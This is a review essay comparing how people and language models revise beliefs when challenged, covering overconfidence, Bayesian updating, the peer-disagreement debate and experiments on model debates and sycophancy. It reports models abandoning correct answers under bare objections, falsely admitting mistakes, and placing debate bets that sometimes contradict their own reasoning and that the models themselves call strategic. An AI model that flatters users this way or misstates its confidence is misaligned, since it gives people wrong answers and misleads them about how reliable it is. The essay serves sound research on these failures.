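# Belief revision under challenge: how people and language models compare

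## What counts as overconfidence and as revising a belief

Belief revision under challenge is when a person changes an answer, or their confidence in it, after encountering disagreement or contrary evidence. Psychologists measure how much people revise their beliefs, and philosophers debate how much they should. The same questions now arise for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write by assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that people increasingly use these models as advisers, so they need to know when the advice is reliable. Users can take little reassurance from a model keeping its answer when questioned if it would have kept a wrong answer just as firmly.

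In 1977, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Suppose a person and a language model both answer "a liqueur", which is right, with 80% confidence. Someone then tells each of them that absinthe is a precious stone. Each can repeat the answer at 80%, keep the answer but drop to, say, 63%, or switch to "a precious stone". Only the switch is visible in the answer, so a researcher has to ask for confidence before and after the challenge to detect the drop. Whether any of these responses is reasonable depends on how often the person or model is right when 80% confident, and on how often the challenger is right.

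### Three senses of overconfidence

Confidence here means the probability that a person or model gives to its own answer being right. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds the share of answers that are right. Someone who is 90% sure on average over 100 questions and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three senses in which psychologists have used the word "overconfidence", and illustrates each with a quiz. A student who believes he got five of ten questions right, when he got three, *overestimates* his performance. A student who believes she came top, when half the class beat her, *overplaces* herself. *Overprecision* is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate, and even people with a low opinion of themselves can show it. If 100 students are each at least 90%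 sure that they scored below five, and 20 of them scored above five, the group was too sure that it had done badly. Roughly 64% of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy found dealt with overestimation, 31% with overprecision and 5% with overplacement.

Overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions as tasks get harder. On hard tasks, people overestimate how well they did but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their own results but believe they did better than others. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, the average participant estimated a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon. Moore and Healy's explanation is that after a quiz, a person knows her own score imperfectly and other people's even less well, so she pulls both estimates towards the score she expected beforehand,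 and pulls the estimate for others further. If she expected five out of ten but the quiz was hard and everyone scored three, she might guess four for herself and four and a half for the others. If it was easy and everyone scored eight, she might guess seven for herself and six for the others. Moore and Healy derive both errors from Bayes' rule, without needing vanity to explain them.

Question difficulty can by itself create a difference between people and models. A person given hard questions may look overconfident and a model given easy ones may look modest, even though the two would behave alike on the same questions. A single test also may not reveal a lasting trait. In a conference poster, Li (2024) reports that overestimation and overplacement are not stable across tasks, but that overprecision may be, depending on how the researcher elicits it.

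Because the absinthe question has only two options, a person who is too sure of "liqueur" both overestimates her performance on that item and has too precise a belief about absinthe, and a researcher cannot tell the two errors apart from her reply. She cannot be too sure that she got it wrong, because she would then be too sure of the other option and would have chosen it. Roughly three quarters of the overestimation studies in Moore and Healy's survey measured confidence item by item in this way. The 20-point excess defined above therefore mixes overestimation with overprecision, and it does not measure overplacement.

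Someone is well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy at every level, so that 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are right. This is a stricter standard than having no overconfidence, which only requires average confidence to equal average accuracy. A person who is 60% sure on half of the questions and 100% sure on the other half, and who gets 80% right in both halves, has zero overconfidence but is 20 points off at both levels. Computer scientists detect such mismatches with the expected calibration error, which they compute by grouping answers by confidence, taking the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. Calibration also differs from the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. Someone who reports 95% confidence in every right answer and 85% in every wrong one separates them perfectly but is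 far too sure of the wrong ones.

Researchers mostly measure people's confidence by asking for it. On a two-option question, the scale runs from 50% to 100%, since anyone less than 50% confident should have picked the other option. For a numerical question, such as the length of the Nile, researchers usually ask for a range that the person is 90% sure contains the answer. Moore and Healy report that such ranges contain it less than half the time. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues examine how people spread probability over all possible values, and describe this overconfidence as too much probability around the favoured answer.

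Researchers can ask a language model to state its confidence in an answer, either as a percentage or in a phrase such as "I'm not sure". They can also infer its confidence from the probability it assigns to the answer's token (the unit of text it produces), or from how often it gives the same answer over several runs. The inferred confidence may differ from the stated confidence.

Steyvers and Peters caution that people may report more or less confidence than their accuracy warrants because of what they stand to gain or lose, for instance when a confident error would have serious consequences. A mismatch between confidence and accuracy may therefore reflect a sensible choice about what to report rather than poor self-knowledge.

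### Measuring a change of mind

The simplest measure of revision is the flip rate, the share of challenged answers that the answerer changes. On questions with a known answer, flips are either harmful revisions, from right to wrong, or beneficial revisions, from wrong to right. People with the same flip rate can end with different scores, depending on how many of their revisions are harmful. Suppose two people each get 70 of 100 two-option questions right, and each change 29 answers after a challenge. The first changes 14 right answers and 15 wrong ones and ends with 71 right, while the second changes 4 right answers and 25 wrong ones and ends with 91 right.

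A flip rate also misses any change in confidence that doesn't change the answer. The person whose confidence in their answer about absinthe fell from 80% to 63% is counted as unmoved, just like the person who stayed at 80%.

For numerical estimates researchers use the weight on advice, which is how far an estimate moves towards an adviser's, as a share of the distance between them:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

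If someone first estimates 100, hears an adviser propose 140 and settles on 112, she has moved 12 of the 40 points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, 0.5 means that she moved halfway toward it, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the adviser gives the same estimate as the person, because the distance between them is zero. Such agreement should make a reasonable person more confident, but a study that records only estimates cannot detect that change.

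A flip rate of 30% or a weight of 0.3 could be too high or too low, depending on who is giving the advice, so neither measure is enough on its own to judge whether beliefs were revised by the right amount.

### What Bayes' rule prescribes

Researchers' most common standard is Bayes' rule, the probability theorem for revising a belief on new evidence. For a two-option question, let *c* be the answerer's initial confidence and *r* the adviser's reliability, the share of such questions that the adviser gets right. Assume that the confidence is calibrated and that the adviser's errors are independent of the answerer's.

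Now imagine 100 questions on which the answerer is 80% sure. She is right on 80 and wrong on 20. An adviser who is right 70% of the time will disagree with her on 30% of the questions that she has right, which is 24, and on 70% of those that she has wrong, which is 14. So disagreement occurs 38 times, and in 24 of those cases she was right. Her confidence after a disagreement should be 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. In general:

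confidence after disagreement = *c*(1 − *r*) / [*c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*r*]

The adviser agrees with her on the other 62 questions, and she is right on 56 of them, so agreement should raise her confidence to about 0.90.

Her confidence thus falls by 17 points after disagreement and rises by 10 after agreement. The asymmetry holds for anyone who is more than 50% sure and faces an adviser who does better than chance. Such a person is more likely to hear agreement than disagreement (here the probability of agreement is 0.62), so agreement is less surprising and should move her less. The possible gain and loss, each multiplied by its probability, must cancel out, since otherwise she could predict her own change of mind and should already have made it. A confident reasoner who moves further on agreement than on disagreement is therefore departing from the rule.

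The following values, computed from the formula, show how confidence should stand after a disagreement.

| First confidence | Adviser right 60% | Adviser right 70% | Adviser right 80% | Adviser right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The answerer should switch wherever the value falls below 0.50, which happens exactly when the adviser's reliability exceeds her own confidence. For example, a Bayesian who is 80% sure switches when an adviser who is right 90% of the time disagrees with her, but not when the adviser is right only 70% of the time.

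The table also shows how overconfidence can be mistaken for stubbornness. The person in the earlier example is 90% sure but right 70% of the time. When an adviser who is also right 70% of the time disagrees, she applies the rule to her 0.9 and ends at 0.79. If she had started from the 0.7 that her record justifies, she would have ended at 0.50. She revised correctly from a starting confidence that was too high, but a researcher who sees only that she barely moved could easily conclude that she responded badly to the disagreement.

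The formula assumes calibration and independence. Independence fails when the adviser has learned from the same sources as the answerer, since both may then repeat the same error and their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies. A bare "are you sure?" names no rival answer, and it counts as evidence against the answer only if the challenger asks it more often after wrong answers than after right ones. If he asks it after 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, a person whose confidence is 0.8 should drop to about 0.67. If he asks it after every answer, her confidence should not change.

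Updating by Bayes' rule differs from averaging. Suppose one person is 80% sure of an answer and a second, on her own evidence, is 70% sure of it. Averaging would lower the first person's confidence to 75%, even though the second person agrees with her. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend a family of updating rules under which testimony can raise a person's confidence higher than anyone first reported, as in the rise to 0.90 above. They call this effect synergy and consider its absence a flaw in other rules. Synergy makes sense if each person's opinion rests on evidence that the other lacks. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), one such rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own when the opinions are about objective chance, such as how likely a given coin is to land heads.

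### The dispute over peer disagreement

In one row of the table, a person who is 80% sure of her answer hears disagreement from an adviser who is right 80% of the time. Her confidence should fall to 0.50, meaning that she should think each of them equally likely to be right. Philosophers call such an adviser an epistemic peer, someone as well informed and as good at judging the question as she is, and they disagree about whether a peer's dissent should lower her confidence that much.

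Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, uses the example of a restaurant bill to argue that disagreement with an equally reliable person should lower one's confidence. Five friends agree to split the bill evenly with a 20% tip. One works out in her head that each share is $43, and another gets $45. The two have a long record of doing such sums and have been right equally often when they differed, and neither is tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen concludes that each should now be about equally confident in the two figures. He welcomes this conclusion because he sees disagreement as an opportunity to correct one's own errors.

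This position is known as the equal weight view, and Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that denying it leads to an absurd result. Two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch a close finish, and each becomes confident that a different horse won. Suppose one of them could reasonably stay 70% sure of being right. She would then have some evidence that she is the better judge, since she probably judged correctly this time and her friend did not. Over many disputed races, she would become almost certain that she is the better judge, without ever checking a result. Elga finds this absurd even if the friend really is the better judge, because she could not learn that by comparing verdicts.

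In Elga's final formulation, a person's confidence in her answer after a disagreement should equal the probability she would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right if such a disagreement arose. This does not always mean averaging the two opinions. If she knew beforehand that her friend cannot think straight in hot weather, and the day is hot, she may favour her own answer. She may also favour it if she calculates that each share of a modest dinner is $28 and her friend says $280, because before doing any sums she would have expected to be right in a dispute where the other answer struck her as insane. But she must not discount her friend merely because they disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this requirement independence and lists it as one of three claims that make up the equal weight view. The other two are that a peer's disagreement is a reason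 to think oneself mistaken, and that this reason is as strong as the reason one's own opinion gives for thinking oneself right.

The most obvious objection is that anyone who followed this advice would have to suspend judgement on almost every controversial matter. Elga replies that people rarely regard their opponents on such matters as peers. Two friends who disagree about abortion have usually disagreed about many related questions too, and each thinks the other got those wrong, so neither expects the other to be right about abortion. A multiplication sum is not tied to other disputed questions in this way. The quiz questions in a typical experiment resemble the sum, so the equal weight view applies fully to them.

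Kelly (2011) argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence. In his central example, two peers have studied the same substantial body of evidence. One gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, so the equal weight view requires both to move to 0.5. But suppose the evidence makes the hypothesis unlikely, and the second person said 0.2 because she saw this. Kelly accepts that she should move a little, but finds it implausible that she should move as far as the person who misread the evidence. In another case, the evidence warrants 0.3, but the peers say 0.7 and 0.9. On the equal weight view, it is reasonable for them to split the difference and believe 0.8, however badly each of them judged the evidence.

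Kelly argues that even someone who has read the evidence correctly should take her critics into account. He imagines a mathematician who shows a valid proof to one colleague after another, all of whom say it is unsound. They are mistaken, but she ought to become less certain, because she knows that she can make mistakes and several competent people believe she has made one. On what Kelly calls the total evidence view, a reasonable opinion depends on both the original evidence and how peers have read it. A proof can outweigh one colleague's doubts, but if enough peers disagree, their disagreement can outweigh almost any evidence.

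Some philosophers go further than Kelly and allow a person to remain wholly unmoved. Peter van Inwagen, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, appeals to insights a person cannot communicate. The standard reply is that the person's opponent may have such insights too, which restores the symmetry between them. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, raises a different difficulty for the equal weight view. Not every philosopher accepts it, so one who does must, by its own standard, become less confident of it. The dispute remains open, though opinion has not favoured Elga's view. *More hope for conciliationism* concedes that conciliationism, the broader position that peer disagreement should significantly lower one's confidence, has received largely negative attention since the early papers.

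When someone is 80% sure of a claim and a peer disagrees, Elga and Christensen think she should lower her confidence to about 50%, whether or not she was right. Kelly thinks the answer depends on how she arrived at 80%. If she read strong evidence correctly, she should end somewhere between 50% and 80%, but if she misjudged the evidence, she may have to fall below 50%. The formula in the previous section cannot settle this disagreement because it takes her initial confidence as given and does not account for whether that confidence was justified.

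How much this disagreement matters depends on the task. A person who half remembers that absinthe is a drink has little evidence she can recheck. Kelly grants that when opinions are all anyone has to go on, each peer's should count equally, so the two sides nearly agree on questions of bare recall. They differ more on problems whose working can be checked, such as a proof or a long calculation. They also differ on how to score an experiment. A researcher who marks every abandoned right answer as a failure relies on an answer key that the person under challenge did not have. By Elga's standard, some of those revisions were reasonable responses to a reliable adviser who happened to be wrong.

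### Three views of models under challenge

Some researchers report that language models show choice-supportive bias, meaning that they are more confident in an option because they have already chosen it. These researchers hold that models resist revision much as people do. Researchers who study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, hold that models give up their answers too easily. Others emphasize how much depends on the method of measurement, a concern that Steyvers and Peters share, and hold that no single measure captures what a person or a model believes.

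## The view that models, like people, stay overconfident when opposed

The strongest evidence for the first view comes from a debate experiment in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025). Language models argued against one another, and after every speech each model estimated its own chance of winning. The models began overconfident and became more confident as they read their opponents' arguments. Prasad and Nguyen compare them to human debaters, who also overrate their chances, but the evidence for this comparison is much weaker than the evidence about the models.

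### How the debates worked

Earlier studies had mostly measured models' confidence on factual questions, with nobody arguing back. Prasad and Nguyen wanted to see how confidence changes under opposition. Between February and May 2025 they tested ten models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six policy motions adapted from the World Schools Debating Championships. In each debate one model argued for the motion and another against it, and each gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. The two sides wrote each speech at the same time, so a model writing its rebuttal had read its opponent's opening speech but not the opponent's rebuttal.

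After each speech, the model placed a bet from 0 to 100 to represent its probability of winning and explained its reasoning. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four set-ups. In one, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself, and the prompt described the opponent as equally capable. In one of these three, the prompt also gave the chance of winning as exactly 50%. In another, both sides could see the bets, which were private in all the other set-ups.

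Confidence in this experiment therefore means the probability of winning, not the probability that the motion is right. A barrister can expect to win a case even if she thinks her client deserves to lose. In Moore and Healy's terms, a debater who bets too high is mainly overplacing herself, because she overestimates how well she compares with her opponent. A model also had to argue its assigned side to the end, so the experiment can detect a loss of confidence but not a switch to the other side.

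### Why the bets reveal overconfidence without a judge

Exactly one side wins each debate, so half of all sides win, whoever the judge is. Calibrated bets must therefore average 50, even if some models debate better than others or one side of a motion is easier to defend. For example, if judges favoured the side opposing the motion 70% of the time, a well-informed debater would bet 70 when opposing and 30 when proposing, and the average would still be 50.

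Prasad and Nguyen could not establish who had won the debates. They tried a jury of six AI judges, but it was unanimous in only 23 of the 60 debates between different models and split evenly in seven. The jury also gave 72% of the debates to the side opposing the motion, and Prasad and Nguyen could not find out why. They did not base their main results on the jury's verdicts. Without reliable verdicts, nobody can check whether a model bet more when it had debated better.

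Prasad and Nguyen also counted the debates in which both sides ended with bets above 75. This outcome is possible in a single debate, although they call it logically impossible. Each side has read its own latest speech but not its opponent's, and two people with different information can both have good reason to be confident. But calibrated debaters could not reach this outcome as often as the models did. It happened in 37 of the 60 debates between different models (61.7%). Those 37 debates produced 74 bets above 75, of which 37 won. In each of the other 23 debates, at most one side bet that high. Even if each of those debates had one such bet and it won, only 60 of the 97 high bets would have succeeded, or 62%.

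The average bet should also stay at 50 from one speech to the next. A debater who starts overconfident but follows Bayes' rule should on average lose confidence as the debate goes on, because her opponent's case will tend to be better than she expected. If the average bet starts too high and then rises, the debaters are revising their confidence in the wrong direction.

### What the models bet

The average bet rose in all four set-ups.

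| Set-up | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates ending with both sides above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies, told that the odds were even | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Copies, with bets visible to both sides | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Average overconfidence grew from 23 points to 33 when different models opposed each other. Even the least confident of the ten models opened at 65 on average. Across all four set-ups, mean confidence rose from about 62.6 at the opening to 72.4 by the end. The paper's summary row gives the opening mean as 72.9, but this repeats the figure for different models.

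The self-debates are stronger evidence of overconfidence, since a model has no reason to think itself better than its own copy. Telling the models that their odds were even lowered the average opening bet to exactly 50, but partly because errors happened to cancel out. While o3-mini bet 50 every time, GPT-4o-mini averaged 57 and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36. Bets still rose by 7 points during these debates. Nearly all of the increase came with the rebuttal, and the final rise of 1.3 points was not statistically significant.

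The bets might be too high because each model bets just after making a speech that its opponent has not yet answered. At the opening, the model has read one speech of its own and none by its opponent. By the end, it has read three of its own and two by its opponent. This lead does not explain why the bets rise, because it stays at one speech throughout.

Prasad and Nguyen slowed the rise by changing the prompt. When they told models to think about why they would win and also why their opponent could, bets rose by only about 3 points, from 67.0 to 70.1. This did little about the initial overconfidence, since the opening average was slightly higher than in the ordinary self-debates. Bets rose more, by 5.7 points, when the prompt had models reason from a third-person perspective. When Prasad and Nguyen falsely told models that they faced a highly skilled debater, bets opened at 63.9 and rose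 by 6.7. The growth in confidence therefore depends a good deal on what the prompt tells the model to consider.

### Whether human debaters do the same

Prasad and Nguyen take their human benchmark from Meer and Van Wesep's *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* (2007), which compared American university debaters' predictions of success with the outcomes of their rounds. They report that these debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, with a standard deviation of 35.1 points. They conclude that people and models are about equally overconfident on average, but that models vary less in their overconfidence and people adjust more to the situation.

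The 65% does not by itself show how overconfident the students were. Accurate bets by the models would average 50, because both sides of every debate placed one. The student sample may not include both sides of every debate, and if the students who took part won 55% of their rounds, they were overconfident by 10 points, not 15. Meer and Van Wesep compared predictions with results and did find the debaters overconfident, so only the size of the error is in doubt.

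Prasad and Nguyen cite one average for the students, 65%, and no later estimate from the same debate. That figure can be compared, at most, with the models' opening bets, and there is no student figure to compare with the models' rise of 10 or 11 points. Meer and Van Wesep studied change over a much longer period. They tested a theory that overconfidence persists because confidence improves performance. It implies that experienced debaters should remain overconfident on average but predict individual results more accurately, and Meer and Van Wesep found both effects. Prasad and Nguyen cite the same work as evidence that people's accuracy improves little with repetition, which is hard to reconcile with its abstract.

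The standard deviations are also weak evidence that people adjust more to the situation. A standard deviation of 35 around an average of 65 is what would result if half the students said 30% and the other half said 100%. Some of that spread may come from people who are more or less confident whatever the situation, and some from people who answer erratically because they find probabilities hard to state, neither of which is adjustment. The models' figure of 7.9 comes from the opening bets of only ten debaters, who had not yet seen any of their opponents' cases. It is also the lowest of the four set-ups. In the self-debates the standard deviation ranged from 13.6 to 16.4, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash alone it reached 27.0 in the ordinary version.

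A closer human counterpart comes from *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions that randomly assigned them to one side of a motion. The debaters prepared for 15 minutes, answered a survey, debated for about an hour and answered another survey before they heard the result. Among other things, they estimated the probability that the side proposing the motion would win at least half of the debates taking place in other rooms. If the debaters had been unbiased, both sides would have given the same estimate on average. Before the debate, however, those proposing the motion gave estimates about 6 points higher than those opposing it.

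A gap of 6 points means that the average debater gave their own side about a 53% chance, where 50% would be unbiased. Schwardmann and colleagues repeated this question after the debate only at the two online competitions, where the gap widened by 1.1 points from 6.9, a change that is not statistically significant. Average confidence in one's own side therefore rose from about 53.5% to 54%, and the margin of error allows for a rise of at most about 2 points. Models' confidence rose by 11 points when they debated copies of themselves.

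The debaters learned more of the opposing case but stayed about as confident in their own. At the online competitions, the number of arguments they could list for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5 on average, and the share of arguments favouring their own side fell from 57.0% to 54.5%. In this respect the results support the view that people stay overconfident when opposed, but they do not show people becoming much more confident, as the models did.

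Even this comparison is imperfect, because the two studies used different questions. Schwardmann and colleagues asked about debates in other rooms to exclude the debaters' confidence in their own skill. A student who thought she had just given a brilliant speech would reveal this in a bet on her own debate, but not in her forecast for the others. Neither study tested whether people also grow more confident of their own victory as a debate proceeds.

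Other human studies follow participants over a series of contests, with feedback between them, and the results vary. *Unskilled and optimistic* reports that competitive bridge players kept overestimating how well they would do, even though they learned their results after each session. Massey and colleagues, in *Hope Over Experience*, found that people making repeated predictions were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks. But Rose and Windschitl (2008), in *How egocentrism and optimism change in response to feedback in repeated competitions*, found that over-optimism declined from round to round in four experiments on multi-round competitions. None of these studies reports confidence rising, but their participants learned how they had done, whereas the models received no verdict between speeches.

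People underrate their chances in contests that are hard for everyone, as in the quiz on Amazonian vegetation. *Are People Excessive or Judicious in Their Egocentrism?* (Windschitl, Rose and colleagues, 2008) attributes this to people's tendency to think mostly about how the conditions affect themselves. If models share this bias, they should bet below 50 in a contest that is hard for both sides. Prasad and Nguyen did not set out to vary difficulty, so their results do not test this prediction.

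### Whether the bets are part of the role

A model that has to argue for one side may bet high because a committed advocate would, in which case its bet is poor evidence of how it rates its chances. Prasad and Nguyen's prompts give some reason to suspect this. Under their templates, the models had to include sections headed "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win" in the rebuttal, and state the importance of "our wins" in the closing speech. The opening template had no such headings, so the models had to start explaining why they were winning at the same point in the debate that their bets started to rise. However, they also had to list weak points in their own responses in the rebuttal.

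*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) gives further grounds for suspicion. It found that models became excessively competitive in debates only one side could win, and that they often reported this in a questionnaire afterwards. A model's behaviour during a contest may therefore differ from its later assessment. Prasad and Nguyen collected the models' final bets during the debate and did not ask the models to reassess it in a neutral role.

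Bluffing is a less likely explanation. Models trying to intimidate their opponents should have bet more when the opponent could see the bet, but opening bets averaged 63.5 when public and 64.1 when private. Still, the models' bets did not always match their private reasoning. Where that reasoning contained an explicit estimate, it disagreed with the bet in 9% of cases when different models faced each other and in 20% when the bets were public. Prasad and Nguyen also found passages in which models acknowledged that they were betting strategically.

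The word "bet" is also ambiguous. Prasad and Nguyen told the models to think of their bets as dollar amounts, hoping to make them more careful. But someone offered a bet at even odds should stake a lot as soon as she thinks she will probably win, so a stake of 80 need not mean a probability of 80%. The models that were told they had an even chance of winning mostly bet close to 50, which suggests that they used the scale as intended, at least at the start.

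Schwardmann and colleagues avoided this problem by paying for accuracy. A debater who gave an event a 70% probability had a 91% chance of a prize if it happened and a 51% chance if it did not. Under this rule, debaters had the best chance of the prize when they reported what they believed. Proposers and opposers still disagreed. At the online competitions, raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros appeared to shrink the gap between them from 9 points to 5, but the difference could have been due to chance.

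This suggests that a debater can play a role and also believe what they argue. The human debaters knew their side had been assigned effectively at random, yet 15 minutes of preparing its case was enough to shift what they thought. Something similar may happen in a language model. Its own one-sided speeches are part of the text it continues when it writes its bet, so they can raise the bet even if no instruction tells it to sound confident. If so, the bets are sincere enough, but they measure the effect of arguing for a side, and a model that had only answered a question might not become more confident when someone disagreed.

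Schwardmann and colleagues list earlier experiments with negotiators that had similar results. In one from 1993, 160 people argued the two sides of a fictitious trial and predicted what the judge would award. Those on the prosecutor's side predicted about $14,500 more than those on the defendant's. On average, the laboratory studies in the list found effects nearly five times as large as those Schwardmann and colleagues measured at the debating competitions. They think publication bias or the choice of especially divisive topics may explain the difference.

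### Confidence when no one assigns a side

Researchers can separate the effects of opposition from those of advocacy by letting models choose their own answers and change them freely. They do this in multi-agent debate, in which several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. The question usually has a known answer, so confidence can again mean the probability of being right.

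Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran such debates on medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects. They compared the debates that ended with a wrong answer with those that ended with a right one. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of each group, but a wrong framing of the problem persisted in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones. Models can therefore hold on to a mistake even when no one has assigned them a side. However, these figures measure the models' errors, not their confidence.

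*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate between copies of one model with a model reviewing its own answer alone. In the worst case, the model Ministral reported an average confidence of 98.1% on a set of hard arithmetic problems but got only 14.4% right. Debate also narrowed the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. On difficult general-knowledge questions, Qwen was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones when working alone, but only 1.4 points after a debate.

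Models' initial confidence also seems to persist. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), models judged whether claims were supported by their sources, and their second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but only 0.10 with whether they were right. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, while those given with 60 to 70% confidence were right 63% of the time. The probability that a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one rose slightly in the second round, from 0.54 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

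These later experiments do not repeat Prasad and Nguyen's bets on newer versions of their ten models. Pitre and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, several of them small. Among the original ten, Prasad and Nguyen found no link between overconfidence and a model's size, its benchmark scores or whether it was built to reason at length before answering. That gives no particular reason to expect more capable models to be less overconfident, but all ten date from early 2025 or before. Repeating the experiments on newer models would be cheap, since the originals cost $13.

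A model can also be overconfident without being hard to persuade. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. When a model successfully defended its answer, its confidence did not fall, as the first view predicts. But when its opponent persuaded it to switch, it often became more confident in the new answer than it had been in the old one. In 577 cases, the first speaker gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence and then corrected it after hearing the other model's argument.

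## The view that models abandon their answers too easily

Researchers who study sycophancy start from a familiar experience with chatbots, in which a user objects to a correct answer without giving a reason and the model apologises and offers a wrong one. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters could not switch answers, because they had to argue their side to the end. Many models that are free to switch do so often. Most of the evidence for this is flip rates, but several studies from 2026 show that a flip rate also counts changes that the challenge did not cause and changes that improved the answer.

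### The first experiments

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, questions from five datasets. A simulated user replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and then asked for a final answer. The assistants sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones, even when they stated high confidence in the right ones. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Sharma and colleagues counted changed answers separately, because an assistant can admit to a mistake without changing its answer.

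In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran the FlipFlop experiment on ten models and seven tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies and answering science questions. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers after a challenge, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average. Every model lost accuracy, but GPT-4 changed 12.8% of its answers, while the smallest Llama 2 model changed 69.4%.

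Each of the ten models changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the flips were not random. Accuracy still fell because most of the models started with more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4 started with about 88 right answers out of 100. It changed 10% of those, losing about nine, and 30% of the 12 wrong ones, gaining four at most. Its measured accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

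Laban and colleagues challenged every answer, right or wrong, so a challenge was no evidence that an answer was wrong. A model should therefore have kept all its answers, but a single conversation doesn't contain enough information to show that. Outside an experiment, people presumably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, so some loss of confidence is reasonable. But by Bayes' rule, switching answers is reasonable only if the challenger's reliability exceeds the model's confidence.

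The wording of the challenge made a large difference. Adding "I don't think so" to "Are you sure?" raised the share of changed answers from 27.3% to 57.3%, although neither version gave a reason or suggested a different answer.

### Ratings that reward agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is how companies train assistants. People pick the reply they prefer from each pair they are shown. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict these choices, and the company trains the assistant to write replies that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree.

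To test this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 such comparisons from a published Anthropic data set. They had GPT-4 describe how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was among the best predictors. But no single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies to score higher on the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

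Human ratings are therefore a likely cause but probably not the only one. Laban and colleagues found flipping both in models trained on human preferences and in models trained without them. They also reduced flipping by training Mistral-7B on artificial conversations of the same kind, which shrank the model's loss of accuracy by 60%.

### Wrong arguments

A bare objection applies social pressure without giving reasons. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse, an argument with as little social pressure as possible. They first instructed a model to argue for a wrong option on a multiple-choice question in one, three, five or ten sentences. In a new session, they put the question to the same model or another one. If that model answered correctly, they showed it the argument and said that this reasoning supported a different choice. The 2,052 questions came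 from MMLU, a test that covers 57 school, university and professional subjects.

Even the most stable of the seven models, Qwen3.5-35B, abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. On average, ten-sentence arguments were hardly more effective than one-sentence arguments, and other models' arguments were about as effective as a model's own. The identity of the challenged model explained 77% of the variation in flip rates, while the identity of the model that wrote the argument explained 12%. The quality of the argument still affected some models. When Nikeghbal and colleagues used the most effective argument available for each question, the flip rate of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 45.8% to 69.4%, but that of GPT-5.1 hardly changed.

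All seven models changed their answers more often, by 7.1 points on average, when the prompt added that the model itself had produced the argument in an earlier session. This is some evidence against the idea that models cling to their own conclusions, but it is not decisive, because the prompt in effect gave the model two conflicting conclusions of its own. A person who learned that she had once reasoned her way to a different answer would also have grounds for doubt. She would have less reason to doubt if she knew she had been told to argue for that answer, but the prompt did not tell the model that it had been.

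Flip rates also varied by subject, from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that models keep their answers more often when they can verify them, which would fit the earlier distinction between sums that can be rechecked and matters of judgement. They ran all the models with reasoning modes off and did not test whether a good argument would lead a model to correct a wrong answer.

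### Groups that agree

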